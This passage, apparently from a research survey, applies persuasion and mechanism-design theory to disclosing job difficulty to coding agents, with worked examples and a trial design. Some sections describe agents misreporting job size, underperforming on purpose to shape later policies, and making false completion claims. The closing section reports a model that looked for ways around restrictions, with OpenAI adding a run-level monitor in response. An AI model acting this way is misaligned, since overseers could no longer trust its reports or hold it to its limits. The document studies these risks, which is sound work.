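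This correction requires the developer to know how good the clue is. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) points out that most earlier work assumes this knowledge. It studies a sender who deals over many rounds with a receiver who has an outside source of information that the sender can neither see nor control. The source has to stay the same throughout, which may not be the case if the developer often replaces the agent or gives it new tools.

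When a coding agent learns the size of a job depends on the kind of job. Delaying disclosure has almost no effect when one command lists every error, but an agent that traces a fault through forty files may learn the size only after the point at which it would have quit. Qwen-3-Coder's early exits after seeing a long error list resemble the quitting at hour 1. It is an open question whether a learned agent would look for the size of a job to decide whether to do it.

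### When people know the truth was available

In the models, the agent judges a policy only by the points it expects, but people may also care why the developer chose the policy. Du and Shahriar (2024), in *Information disclosure in mitigating moral hazard*, tested the theory in an experiment where an agent considers a task of uncertain difficulty. As the theory predicts, delayed disclosure outperformed both immediate disclosure and no disclosure, but only when the principal, who corresponds to the developer, did not have the option of immediate disclosure.

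When the principal could choose between the two policies and chose delay, delay lost its advantage. Du and Shahriar attribute this to intention-based reciprocity, a tendency to respond to the motives behind an action as well as its results. A person who learns at hour 4 that the job is hard may accept this if the news could not have come sooner, but may resent a principal who could have said so at the start.

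Standard theory doesn't predict this difference, because the agent's information and payoffs under delayed disclosure are the same in both cases. In the invented queue, a little resentment is enough to produce it. At hour 4, an agent with a hard job is 2 points better off finishing than stopping. If it would give up more than 2 points to avoid rewarding the developer, it stops, and the average falls from 8 hours to 4. If the developer tells the truth at hour 2 instead, the agent is indifferent between finishing and stopping even without resentment, so any resentment would make it stop.

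The choice of policy can also reveal how hard a job is. A developer who looks at the job before choosing may prefer to tell the agent immediately if it is easy, so the agent could take a delay as a sign that the job is hard. Choosing one policy for the whole queue before looking at any job avoids this problem but does not remove the resentment.

The experiment is direct evidence against assuming that an agent's knowledge of the policy is harmless, but its subjects were people. A learned agent has no wages or pride at stake, although it may have picked up patterns of reciprocity from human writing. It usually sees only its own prompt, so it may not know that the developer had another option unless it reads the developer's planning notes in the repository.

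### Short-sighted and far-sighted agents

How an agent responds to an announced policy also depends on how far ahead it looks. Gan and colleagues compare a short-sighted agent, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a far-sighted one, which also considers later rewards and messages.

We can turn their smallest example into a coding job by renaming the actions. The agent can do a safe chore that earns it 0.1 points, or attempt a repair by one of two methods. The right method earns the agent and the developer 1 point each, while the wrong one loses the agent 1 point. Each method is right half the time, and only the developer knows which is right at the moment. After a repair, the agent can write documentation, which earns it 0.1 points and the developer 10, or attempt another repair. Rewards at each step count half as much as those at the step before.

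| Agent | What the developer does | What the agent does | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | Gives no hints | Does the chore | 0 |
| Short-sighted | Always names the right method | Repairs, then writes documentation | 6 |
| Far-sighted | Always names the right method | Repairs again and again | 1.33 |
| Far-sighted | Gives hints that are right 55 percent of the time | Repairs, then writes documentation | 5.55 |
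| Far-sighted | Always names the right method, but stops for good if the agent skips the documentation | Repairs, then writes documentation | 6 |

The short-sighted agent writes the documentation because 0.1 points is more than nothing. The far-sighted agent never writes it, because it sees that another repair with a reliable hint is worth far more. The developer can make the hints less reliable, so that returning for another is less attractive, or threaten to withdraw them. The threat works better here, but only if the developer can commit to carrying it out. Once the agent has disobeyed, the developer earns nothing without hints and would do better to start giving them again.

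A good policy is also harder to compute against a far-sighted agent than against a short-sighted one. Gan and colleagues show that the best policy against a short-sighted agent can be found in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Against a far-sighted agent, finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve many famous problems for which no fast method is known. They prove this by translating one of those problems, finding the largest set of points in a network with no two linked, into a persuasion problem. If λ is the number of stages at which the agent is uncertain, guaranteeing even a fraction 1/λ^(1−ε) of the best payoff is NP-hard for any fixed ε above 0.

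That result covers policies whose messages depend only on the current stage of the job. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) shows that a policy that also uses the history of the job can do strictly better, because an agent needs a larger reward to stay if it passed up good opportunities earlier than if it had none.

Storing a rule for every possible history would take too much space. Bernasconi and colleagues replace the history with a single number, the minimum future reward that the developer has promised the agent. At each step the developer recommends an action and sets the promise for the next step. If the developer keeps every promise and the agent ignores gains from disobedience smaller than some small amount ε, a fast method can find a policy at least as good for the developer as the best one that leaves the agent nothing to gain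 by disobeying. In the queue with half the jobs easy, the promise starts at 2 points. Just before the agent learns the truth at hour 4, it is ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, because the agent has already worked the first 4 hours.

The hardness result concerns the worst case among large problems with many stages. A policy with one or two disclosures needs only the arithmetic already given, so the result is less of an obstacle than it first appears. The assumption about the agent's foresight matters more. Gan and colleagues also consider an "advice-myopic" agent, which plans ahead but assumes that it will receive no more messages. The three kinds of foresight give very different results for the queue with one easy job in ten.

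| How the agent looks ahead | Hard jobs the developer can label "promising", of 90 | Average hours per job |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next hour | 0 | 0 |
| Plans the whole job but expects no further message | 15 | 2.2 |
| Plans the whole job and expects the truth at hour 4 | 30 | 4.0 |

An agent that considers only the next hour never starts, even on an easy job, because it loses 1 point in that hour and earns nothing. The Qwen model is more willing to begin repairs for partial credit, which would also fit a short-sighted agent. A developer who does not know how far ahead an agent looks can put the label on 15 hard jobs. Both agents that plan the whole job will then start, though a fully far-sighted one would have accepted 30.

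### When the agent has private knowledge

So far the developer has known more than the agent about everything except the agent's own clues. An AI agent may also know more than the developer about its own abilities, or have an objective that the developer cannot observe. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) gives a general framework for this case. At each date, the actions the agent can carry out, its objective, its beliefs, and its ability to gather information are all private. The agent reports to the developer, who decides which actions to allow and recommends one. The agent may then learn more before it acts, possibly unobserved.

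A policy in this framework has to get the agent both to report truthfully (honesty) and to follow the recommendation (obedience). Tian shows that the developer cannot check the two separately, because an agent can lie in its report and then choose whichever action benefits it most given the lie.

The queue example shows why. Suppose the agent can see at once whether a job is easy, so delayed disclosure no longer works, but the developer can now set the reward. If the agent reports an easy job, the developer offers 10 points and recommends 4 hours of work. If it reports a hard one, the developer offers 12 points and recommends 12 hours. An agent with an easy job can gain by reporting "hard" and stopping at hour 4, when the job is finished. It then keeps 12 − 4 = 8 points, instead of the 10 − 4 = 6 it would keep by reporting truthfully. A check that assumes the agent will work the recommended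 hours misses this, because an agent that reported "hard" and worked all 12 hours would keep 12 − 12 = 0 points.

Evidence can close this gap. Tian's framework includes one-sided verification, in which an agent can hide something it has but cannot fake something it lacks. If the developer awards 12 points only after checking the agent's list of the forty files that need changes, an agent with a small bug cannot qualify. If half the jobs are easy, the developer awards an average of 11 points per job, compared with 12 if it has to offer the higher reward for every job. Both are more than the 10 points it awards when the agent starts without knowing the job's size and learns it at hour 4.

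One-sided verification also lets a capable agent pass for a weaker one by underperforming on purpose, which can distort the measurements a disclosure policy depends on. In the queue with one easy job in ten, a developer who thinks the agent will take on jobs of at most 8.8 hours should label only 15 hard jobs promising instead of 30. An agent whose true limit is 10 hours would gain from that mistake, earning 60 − 30 = 30 points per 100 jobs instead of breaking even. A far-sighted agent that expects its test results to shape later policies therefore has a reason to look less willing than it is.

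The framework also gives the developer a way to respond. Tian separates what an agent can do from what it is authorised to do, and a developer can often enforce the limits of authorisation in software. For example, the developer could block searches of the whole repository for the first 2 hours, so that the agent cannot discover the size of the job too early. This only makes sense if the agent can do useful work without the search, and it may slow down easy jobs.

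Tian also considers how much of the evidence from monitoring a developer should disclose. Better monitoring never hurts a developer who is free to ignore the results, but publishing all of them can, because what the agent learns may change whether it later reports honestly or follows recommendations. The developer may therefore do better to disclose only some results. It can decide how to monitor and what to disclose separately only when the disclosure doesn't change the agent's gain from lying or disobeying.

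These theorems assume an agent with a coherent objective and a developer who commits to the whole arrangement at the start. Tian cites studies of deception and deliberate underperformance in AI systems as motivation, but the framework does not show that any particular trained agent plans its reports this way.

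## Checking the policy against an agent that learns from experience

An agent can respond to a disclosure policy without knowing what the policy is or considering why the developer chose it. It accepts the next job labelled "promising" if the reward for earlier ones usually exceeded the effort they took, and declines if it usually fell short. An agent can learn to do this through training or from a memory of earlier jobs.

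In the queue where one job in ten is easy, the agent gains 6 points on a 4-hour easy job and loses 2 on a 12-hour hard one, if it keeps working after learning at hour 4 that the job is hard. If the developer calls every job promising, the agent loses an average of 1.2 points per job and learns to refuse. A rational agent would ignore this uninformative label from the start, while a learning agent does so only after losing some points, but both end up working 0 hours.

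### Leaving a margin

The policy calculated earlier, which puts the label on one hard job in three, relies on the agent doing what the developer prefers when it is indifferent between accepting and declining. Both options have been worth the same to a learning agent, so it has no reason to favor the one the developer prefers, and its choice depends on chance.

The developer can leave a margin by labelling only one hard job in four. In 100 jobs, 10 easy ones and an average of 22.5 hard ones then get the label. The agent gains 60 − 45 = 15 points on them, or about 0.46 per accepted job. The average working time per job falls from 4.0 hours to (10 × 4 + 22.5 × 12)/100 = 3.1 hours.

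This margin is small compared with the difference between a gain of 6 points and a loss of 2. The agent needs about 250 accepted jobs before its average gain is twice the standard error, the usual measure of how far chance moves an average. An agent that gave up for good as soon as its running total fell below zero would do so in 86 percent of cases, most often after the first job. If it gave up only after losing 20 points, it would do so in 23 percent of cases. Under the policy with no margin, it would always give up eventually. An agent that declines a job usually doesn't find out what the job would have earned, so it can correct a mistaken refusal only by occasionally trying a promising job again.

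The margin also depends on whether the agent continues at hour 4. An agent that has not yet learned to continue loses 4 points on each hard job instead of 2. It averages (60 − 90)/32.5, or about −0.9 points per accepted job, and may learn to refuse promising jobs before it discovers that finishing them gains points on average. The developer could start by putting the label on fewer than 15 of the 90 hard jobs, so that even an agent that quits at hour 4 gains points on average by accepting, and label more once the agent has learned to finish.

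### Learning in training and after deployment

In reinforcement learning, a training program runs the agent on many tasks and makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. If the tasks include the developer's messages, the agent can learn how informative each message is. It will learn to weigh reward against work only if the scoring subtracts points for work. An agent that gets 10 points for finishing a job and loses none for the hours it spends will learn to accept every job, whatever its difficulty label.

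A model's parameters usually stay fixed after deployment, so the agent keeps responding to "promising" in the way that was rewarded during training. If the developer then put the label on every job, the agent might keep responding to it for a long time. But an agent trained on uninformative labels may keep ignoring them even when they become accurate.

An agent with fixed parameters can still adapt if it keeps notes on past jobs and reads them before starting a new one. The notes have to record the message, the result and the hours worked for every job, because a log of only finished repairs would make promising jobs look better than they are. If the provider later trains a new model on these records, learning resumes in large steps, because the old model may handle thousands of jobs before the new one replaces it.

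The theorems below assume the agent updates after every round. They fit an agent that keeps good notes, or one still in training, better than a deployed model that retains no memory of past jobs.

### Leading the agent on

Suppose the agent adds up everything it has ever earned from accepting jobs labelled "promising", counts every payoff equally, and accepts as long as the total is positive. A developer without commitment could try to exploit this by building up trust first. It would put the label only on the easy jobs among the first 1,000, and then on every job after that.

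| Stage | Jobs | Agent's points | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on easy jobs only | 1,000 | +600 | 400 |
| Label on every job | 500 | −600 | 5,600 |
| Both stages | 1,500 | 0 | 6,000 |

The agent loses 1.2 points per job in the second stage, so it accepts about 500 jobs before using up its gain. The average over all 1,500 jobs is 4.0 hours, the same as under the committed policy. The averages match because each easy job earns the agent enough to cover its losses on three hard ones, whether the developer spreads the hard jobs evenly or saves them for the end. Misleading the agent also leaves the developer with an agent that refuses promising jobs.

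An agent with a shorter memory is harder to exploit. If it considers only its last 50 accepted jobs, it stops after about 42 jobs with the empty label. If the developer could win back its trust with another 500 honestly labelled jobs and repeat the cycle, the average would be only 1.2 hours per job.

### What a developer can secure without commitment

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2025) studies this situation in general. In each round, the agent uses what it has learned from earlier rounds to choose how to respond to each possible message. The developer chooses the policy for that round without having committed to it in advance. The results depend on the agent's learning method only through its regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned with the best fixed response to each message.

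Write s(t) for the message in round t, a(t) for the agent's action, and v for its payoff in that round. The agent's regret over T rounds is at most Reg(T) if, for every fixed rule d that assigns an action to each message, the expected value of

Σ [v(d(s(t))) − v(a(t))]

is at most Reg(T). The agent is a no-regret learner if Reg(T)/T shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

In the queue, the fixed rule of declining every job earns 0 points. A no-regret learner therefore cannot lose more than a vanishing amount per job in the long run, so the developer cannot get an average of much more than 4.0 hours, whatever messages it sends.

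The developer can also get close to that figure without binding itself. Let U* be the most it could earn per round with commitment against a rational agent. Lin and Chen prove that a developer facing a no-regret learner can earn an average of at least

U* − O(√(Reg(T)/T)),

where O(·) means "at most a constant times". It only has to use one well-chosen policy in every round. A rational agent needs a reason to believe that the developer will keep to the policy, but a learning agent responds to what the messages have been worth so far.

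The square root comes from the margin that the chosen policy needs. Suppose the agent loses 34 points per 1,000 jobs through its mistakes. The table shows how much those mistakes could hurt the developer if the agent made all of them by declining promising jobs.

| Share of hard jobs labelled "promising" | Hours per job without mistakes | Hours per job in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4.0 | 0 |
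| 3/10 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 1/4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 1/6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

With no margin, the agent loses nothing by declining, so it could refuse every promising job and still have no regret. A larger margin means the agent loses more with each refusal, but it leaves fewer hard jobs with the label. At this level of mistakes, labelling one hard job in four gives the best worst case. The best margin is proportional to the square root of the loss from the agent's mistakes, so if that loss is a quarter as large, the best margin is half as large.

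Lin and Chen show that this square root cannot be avoided in general. The guarantee also improves slowly. With standard learning methods, total regret grows with √T, so the developer's possible shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

### Which learning rules a developer can exploit

A no-regret learner is safe from exploitation in the queue, where the agent only chooses between accepting and declining, but it may not be when there are three or more actions. This example is adapted from Lin and Chen. Half of the jobs have a small bug and half have a large one. The developer cares only about audits, which are useful to it when the bug is large and wasteful when the bug is small.

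| Action | Agent, small bug | Agent, large bug | Developer, small bug | Developer, large bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The developer gains nothing from even the best committed policy. A rational agent will rewrite if it thinks a large bug is more likely than not, and audits do not benefit the developer on average when the chance of a large bug is 50% or less.

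Now suppose the agent can tell after each job what each action would have earned, and always takes the action with the highest total so far for the message it has received. For 500 jobs, the developer sends message A when the bug is small and message B when it is large. The agent learns to patch after A and rewrite after B. For the next 500 jobs, the developer swaps the messages.

After A, the bug is now large, and three failed patches use up the 2.5 points that patching has earned. Rewriting would succeed, but its record after A is still −250 from the first half, so auditing looks better. The agent audits about 247 large bugs, earning the developer 2 points each. After B, it keeps rewriting small bugs, because its earlier gain of 250 points lasts until the end. The developer averages about 0.5 points per job.

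The agent has almost no regret, since no single response to either message would have done noticeably better over all 1,000 jobs. But it would have gained nearly 250 points if it had rewritten instead every time it audited after message A. This missed gain is called swap regret because it comes from swapping one action for another wherever the agent took it. A no-swap-regret learner also keeps its average missed gain from such swaps close to zero.

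Against a no-swap-regret learner, the developer can get at most U* + O(SReg(T)/T) per round, where SReg(T) bounds the swap regret. This limit holds even if the developer knows the learning method and changes the policy every round. The proof treats the message and the agent's choice as a single, more detailed message. An agent with little swap regret responds almost optimally to that detailed message, so the developer can do little better than with a committed policy.

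Lin and Chen prove that a developer can sometimes get much more than U* from a "mean-based" learner, which almost never responds to a message with an action whose total past reward for that message is well below another action's. Several standard no-regret methods are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts towards the actions with the highest totals. It is unclear whether a trained language model behaves like any of these learners. A language model may also treat similarly worded messages as the same, whereas the learner in the theory keeps a separate record for each message.

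The ceiling can fail as well if the agent has private information, such as a clue from searching the repository.

### When the developer is learning too

Lin and Chen's developer knows everything about the problem except the agent's exact learning method. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies a developer who does not know what the agent believes before it receives any message. The agent is rational, and its starting belief is fixed but may be wrong. The developer tries different policies and infers the belief from the agent's responses.

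In the queue, the unknown belief is the share p of jobs that the agent expects to be easy. If the developer announces that a fraction f of the hard jobs will carry the "promising" label, an agent that considers only the current job accepts a promising one when

f ≤ 3p/(1 − p).

The developer can test f = 1/2 first, then 1/4 if the agent declines or 3/4 if it accepts. Each answer halves the range in which the agent's limit can lie, so ten answers are enough to find it to within about a thousandth.

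An agent that looks ahead can mislead this search. Suppose it correctly believes that one job in ten is easy, and the developer is testing f = 1/4. Accepting a promising job would earn the agent an average of 0.46 points. If it declines, the developer may conclude that it expects only one job in twenty to be easy. To get an agent with that belief to work, the developer would label only about 14 in every 100 hard jobs, instead of 30. The agent would then gain about 0.32 points per job from then on, instead of breaking even.

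Li and Lin limit this manipulation by making the developer wait before acting on what it observes. The developer records the agent's response the first time the test message appears, then keeps the same policy for m more rounds and ignores everything the agent does during that time. The recorded response affects the policy only after those rounds. If the developer also used the later responses, the agent could misbehave near the end of the wait and benefit almost immediately.

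The delay works because the agent is impatient. Let γ be its discount factor, the value it places on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, misbehaving can bring the agent at most

γ^(m+1)/(1 − γ)

in later rounds. In the queue with γ = 0.9 per job, declining the test job would gain the agent about 2.8 points if the policy changed at once, but only 0.35 after a wait of 20 jobs. That is less than the 0.46 points it gives up by declining. With γ = 0.99, the developer would have to wait about 420 jobs.

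The agent may still misbehave when the test is so close to its limit that it loses almost nothing by declining. The resulting error in the developer's estimate is small, and a longer wait makes it smaller. After the search, the developer adds a margin to the policy to allow for the remaining error.

Li and Lin measure the result by the developer's regret, which is different from the agent's regret in the previous model. It is the total amount by which the developer falls short of what it would have earned over T rounds if it had known the agent's belief and used the best one-round policy each time. They prove that this shortfall is at most

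O(log² T / (1 − γ)).

The total shortfall grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The total is larger when the agent is more patient. One logarithm comes from the number of tests, and the other comes from the wait after each test, which has to be longer when the developer needs a more accurate estimate.

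However, the guarantee has large constants. With the queue's payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, the formula in the proof allows a shortfall of about 91,000 over the first 100,000 jobs, where 100,000 would mean earning nothing. Over a million jobs it allows about 102,000. The bound is therefore almost uninformative for a queue of a few thousand jobs, although a real search could finish far sooner. Ten tests with a wait of 20 jobs each would take about 300 jobs but give a less accurate estimate.

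If the agent is fully patient (γ = 1), no learning method can stop the developer's shortfall from growing in proportion to the number of rounds, because the agent will accept a loss now for a gain at any later date. But patience helps a developer who already knows the agent's belief. In one of Li and Lin's examples, the best one-round policy earns the developer 0.70. Over two rounds with a fully patient agent, the developer can average 0.775 per round by recommending its favourite action in the first round, regardless of the facts, and giving much more useful advice in the second. The agent follows the first recommendation because the developer will otherwise tell it nothing in the second round.

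How patient a learned agent is across jobs probably depends on how it was scored in training. If each job was scored separately and the agent remembers nothing afterwards, it gains nothing by misleading the developer about later jobs. An agent trained on its total score over a long series of jobs has more reason to mislead. Li and Lin's result does not cover an agent whose belief also changes with experience, and Lin and Chen leave the case where both sides learn to future work.

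### Policies an agent can work out from a few rounds

A developer may be willing to commit to a policy but have no way to show it to the agent, which then has to infer the policy from past jobs. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, model an agent that counts how often each message has come with each state of the world. It treats these frequencies as the true probabilities and chooses the action that looks best. After each round it sees the true state, even if its action would not have revealed it.

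The table applies this model to the queue. The agent has seen the true size of 20 or 100 promising jobs, and it accepts the next one if at least a quarter of them were easy. As before, it carries on at hour 4.

| Share of hard jobs labelled "promising" | Average hours, agent has seen 20 | Average hours, agent has seen 100 | Average hours, agent knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
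| 1/4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 1/6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The policy that is best for an informed agent achieves little more than half its promised value, even after the agent has seen 100 examples. Exactly a quarter of the jobs it labels promising are easy, so the share the agent observes is about as likely to fall below a quarter as above it. Labelling one in four hard jobs as promising does better because about 31 percent of the jobs with that label are then easy, which is far enough above a quarter for the agent to detect from a long record.

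Probine and colleagues derive a general limit on what the developer loses because the agent has to infer the policy. If the developer's payoff lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss after k rounds is at most

Σ √(p(s)/k) × ν(s)/d(s),

added up over all messages s. Here p(s) is how often the developer sends the message, and ν(s) measures how uncertain the agent should still be after receiving it. The distance d(s) runs from the belief that the message should produce to the nearest belief at which the agent would switch to another action. In the policy with no margin, d(s) is zero for "promising", so the formula gives no guarantee at all.

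Policies with fewer messages also do better under the formula. If the developer sends every message equally often and ν(s)/d(s) is the same for each, the limit grows with the square root of the number of messages. A developer who replaced two messages with eight would need four times as many rounds for the same guarantee, because the agent would see each message less often.

Probine and colleagues look for good policies for this setting by repeatedly adjusting a policy to raise the developer's expected payoff, taking the agent's errors into account. This worked best when the agent had seen few rounds. In an example about public safety alerts, the method produced policies that used fewer messages than policies designed for people who know the policy, and that made people's best actions more distinct. A developer could likewise use two clearly different labels, even though a finer set would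 give a higher payoff with an agent that knew the policy.

A coding agent usually has less to learn from than the agent in this model, because it does not see how long the jobs it declines would have taken. The developer could add the true size of declined jobs to the agent's notes. This would let an agent recover from an unlucky start, and it has no downside for the developer as long as the policy really leaves the agent better off.

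### Tests on learned agents

A limited search found no experiment in which reinforcement-learning or language-model agents learned over many tasks how to respond to a developer's messages about difficulty or reward. Two studies of language models in persuasion games come closest. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the theory of Bayesian persuasion to build a benchmark, but the benchmark measures how well models change opinions, not how long they work.

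*Information Bargaining* (2025) has language models play persuasion games in 87 settings. It first compared five models' answers with published theory in 62 of those settings and kept the two that matched closely enough, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, both reasoning models. Their play suggests that a receiver can understand the structure of the game and adopt a more sophisticated rule than simply responding to each message.

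That evidence covers agents that anticipate a policy by reasoning, not agents that learn its value from experience. It also comes from only two of the five models tested, selected because they agreed with the theory. The experiments on grading notices and stated difficulty described earlier measured how models responded to a message in a single run, so they do not show whether a false or unprofitable message loses its effect when repeated.

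## Testing the policy and weighing its costs

In theory, delaying the truth about how hard a job is can make an agent do more work, even if the agent knows the developer will do this. It is unclear whether a learned agent would respond this way, or continue to after many jobs. A developer can find out by running the same jobs under different disclosure policies, and should then weigh any gain against the harm the policy may do.

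### Four policies on the same jobs

The trial can use jobs like those in the 4-hour and 12-hour example, half of them easy and half hard. With a learned agent, the developer would measure time in steps or tokens instead of hours.

| Policy | Message at the start | Message at hour 4 | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate truth | Size of the job | Neutral | A finished job |
| Silence | Neutral | Neutral | A finished job |
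| Delayed truth | Neutral | Size of the job | A finished job |
| Immediate truth with partial credit | Size of the job | Neutral | Each verified part |

The neutral messages mention the job without describing its size. They control for the interruption itself, since an agent under delayed truth might work longer simply because a message arrived at hour 4.

The developer runs each policy in two versions. In the unexplained version, the agent sees only the messages. In the explained version, the prompt also states the rule, the share of easy jobs, and the fact that the developer knew each job's size from the start. The prompt includes this last fact because, with people, delaying disclosure lost its advantage when the principal could have told them the truth at once. The hour-4 message should repeat the rule, because OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports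 that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

The developer then needs to repeat both versions with an experienced agent, such as one that has notes on 20 earlier jobs under the same policy. The notes can come from completed runs, with a new random sample drawn each time. Some runs should use equally long notes about unrelated jobs, because a long text can affect an agent whatever it contains. Anthropic warns in *Context windows* that a model's accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows.

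### What to count

The main outcome is verified progress on the hard jobs. The developer should count every run, even if the agent quit before hour 4. If 60 of 100 agents reach hour 4 and 45 of them finish, the policy's completion rate is 45 percent. Dividing by 60 would give 75 percent, because it leaves out the 40 agents that stopped before they were told how hard the job really was.

False completion claims, in which the agent reports that it has finished but the check shows that it has not, need a separate count. A policy might raise finished jobs from 40 to 55 in 100 but also raise false claims from 5 to 25. If each false claim cancels out the value to the developer of one finished job, the net result falls from 35 to 30.

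The developer should also count workarounds and attempts to get past restrictions, as well as hours spent on easy jobs after they were complete.

### How many runs

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the agent finished the job, the number of runs needed in each condition is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² = 3.92 / d²,

where d is the difference in success rates that the trial should be able to detect. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its power). The value 0.25 is the variance of the outcome when half the runs succeed.

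| Difference to detect | Runs per condition to compare two policies | Runs per condition to compare two gains |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 196 |
| 10 points | 392 | 784 |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 3,136 |

About 100 runs per condition are therefore enough to detect whether telling agents the truth after a delay raises the completion rate by 20 percentage points over telling them immediately. Testing whether the gain persists when the delay is explained takes more runs, because the developer has to compare two gains and chance affects both. If delay raises the completion rate by 20 points when unexplained but by only 10 when explained, detecting the difference takes 784 runs per condition.

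Four policies, two versions and two levels of experience make 16 conditions, or 1,600 runs on hard jobs at 100 runs per condition. A developer with a smaller budget could begin with 200 runs that compare delayed disclosure with immediate, truthful disclosure, explaining the policy to the agent in both cases. If the agent doesn't work longer when disclosure is delayed, delay could help only with an agent that doesn't know the policy, and that agent may learn to discount the messages.

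### Reading the results

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Delay beats immediate truth in every condition | The gain survives both explanation and experience |
| Delay helps only when unexplained | The agent anticipates, and responds badly to the policy |
| Delay helps only when explained | The agent anticipates, and starts because it expects the truth |
| The gain shrinks with relevant notes but not with unrelated ones | The agent has learned that continuing did not pay |
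| The gain appears only with relevant notes | The agent has learned that continuing does pay |
| Delay and immediate truth give similar results throughout | The policy has no useful effect |

An agent may also work longer after an explanation because it takes the explanation as an instruction to persist. A queue with fewer easy jobs is a better test. If 30 percent of jobs are easy, a rational agent that knows this will start only if it expects to be told the truth at hour 4, because 30 percent lies between the two starting thresholds calculated earlier (25 percent with the promise of the truth and 40 percent without it). If 20 percent are easy, it should decline even with that promise. An agent that starts equally often in both queues is probably not making this calculation.

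Two policies can produce similar results in a trial even if one works better. With 100 runs per condition, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points on either side of the measured difference, and with 392 runs, about 7. The developer should decide before the trial on the smallest gain worth having, and reject the policy as useless only if the whole interval falls below that gain.

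If telling the agent the true size of the job at hour 4 works no better than never telling it, the message has added nothing. If giving partial credit works as well as the delayed message, the developer can tell the agent the size of the job at the start.

### Jobs that nobody can finish

The example assumes that the agent can finish every hard job in 12 hours. Real queues contain jobs with faulty tests, missing files or contradictory requirements. Let x be the share of hard jobs that are impossible. An agent that learns at hour 4 that its job is hard, but not whether it is possible, gains on average

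(1 − x) × 10 − 8

points by working another 8 hours. This is negative once x exceeds 1/5. If more than one hard job in five is impossible, the agent should quit every hard job at hour 4, and the policy no longer gets any of them finished.

The policy is wasteful even below that limit. If exactly one hard job in five is impossible, 10 jobs in every 100 take 12 hours each and produce nothing, which uses up 120 of the 800 hours worked.

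An intermediate check would reduce the waste. If the agent can tell at hour 8 whether the job is possible, it gains 2 points by continuing past hour 4 on a possible job and loses 4 on an impossible one, so continuing is worthwhile as long as x is at most 1/3. The developer could also remove suspect jobs from the queue beforehand, including those on which agents fail far more often than expected from their predicted difficulty.

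A learned agent may not make any of these calculations. If it takes "this job is hard" to mean that more effort will finish it, it may spend 8 hours on a job that a faulty test makes impossible. So if the developer knows how many hard jobs turn out to be impossible, the message should include that number. Adding a few deliberately impossible jobs to the trial would show whether the agent stops and reports accurately, continues until a cap ends the run, or falsely claims success.

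Disclosing the difficulty late also makes quitting more harmful. In its published guidance for Claude, Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through, because incomplete work can do more damage than none. A developer who reveals the difficulty at hour 4 invites the agent to reconsider when the code may be half changed. The agent should work on a copy so that the developer can discard an abandoned repair.

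### When a missing fact makes the work worse

The size of a job affects both whether an agent should do it and how. An agent that knows a fault runs through forty files can look for a common cause from the start. If it learns this only at hour 4, it may have to discard some of its early work. At that point a hard job needs at least 8 more hours and the agent will accept at most 10 more, so delaying disclosure fails if the agent has to redo more than 2 of its first 4 hours of work.

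Withholding information can still make sense if the agent might use it to do harm. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who lets an AI choose which patients to treat without knowing whether the AI shares the designer's goals. The designer can limit how informative the patient data are and fix the number of patients treated. Better data help an aligned AI find the patients who will benefit, but also help a misaligned one find those the treatment will harm.

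For example, suppose a treatment helps 40 patients in 100 and harms the other 60. The designer gains 1 point for each patient helped and loses 1 point for each patient harmed. Without further data, the designer does best to treat nobody and scores 0. If the data identify exactly who benefits and the AI must treat 40 patients, the designer scores 40 with an aligned AI and −40 with a misaligned one.

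The designer can improve this ratio by limiting the data in one direction only. Suppose the data can show that a patient is certain to benefit, but can never put anyone's chance of benefit below 25 percent. The data can then identify at most 20 patients who are certain to benefit. If the AI must treat 20 patients, the best score is 20 and the worst is −10, because even the patients with the worst prospects have a 25 percent chance of benefiting. Fudenberg and Liang find that this kind of one-sided limit is best for a group in which most patients would not benefit.

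Their model concerns treatment decisions rather than effort, but a developer can ask the same question about each fact it considers withholding. Knowing the number of files in a repair helps a cooperative agent plan, and an uncooperative one can do little with it except quit. The contents of a hidden test suite are far more useful to an uncooperative agent, which could write code that passes the tests without fixing the fault. The risk of misuse is therefore a better reason to hide the tests than to hide the size of the job.

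### The risks of a more persistent agent

A policy that keeps an agent working on hard tasks also gives it more time to do something unwanted. OpenAI describes this risk in a model it trained to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around it. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed the problem, so it paused internal access to the model.

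OpenAI then built new evaluations from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole run, because steps that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access under continued monitoring.

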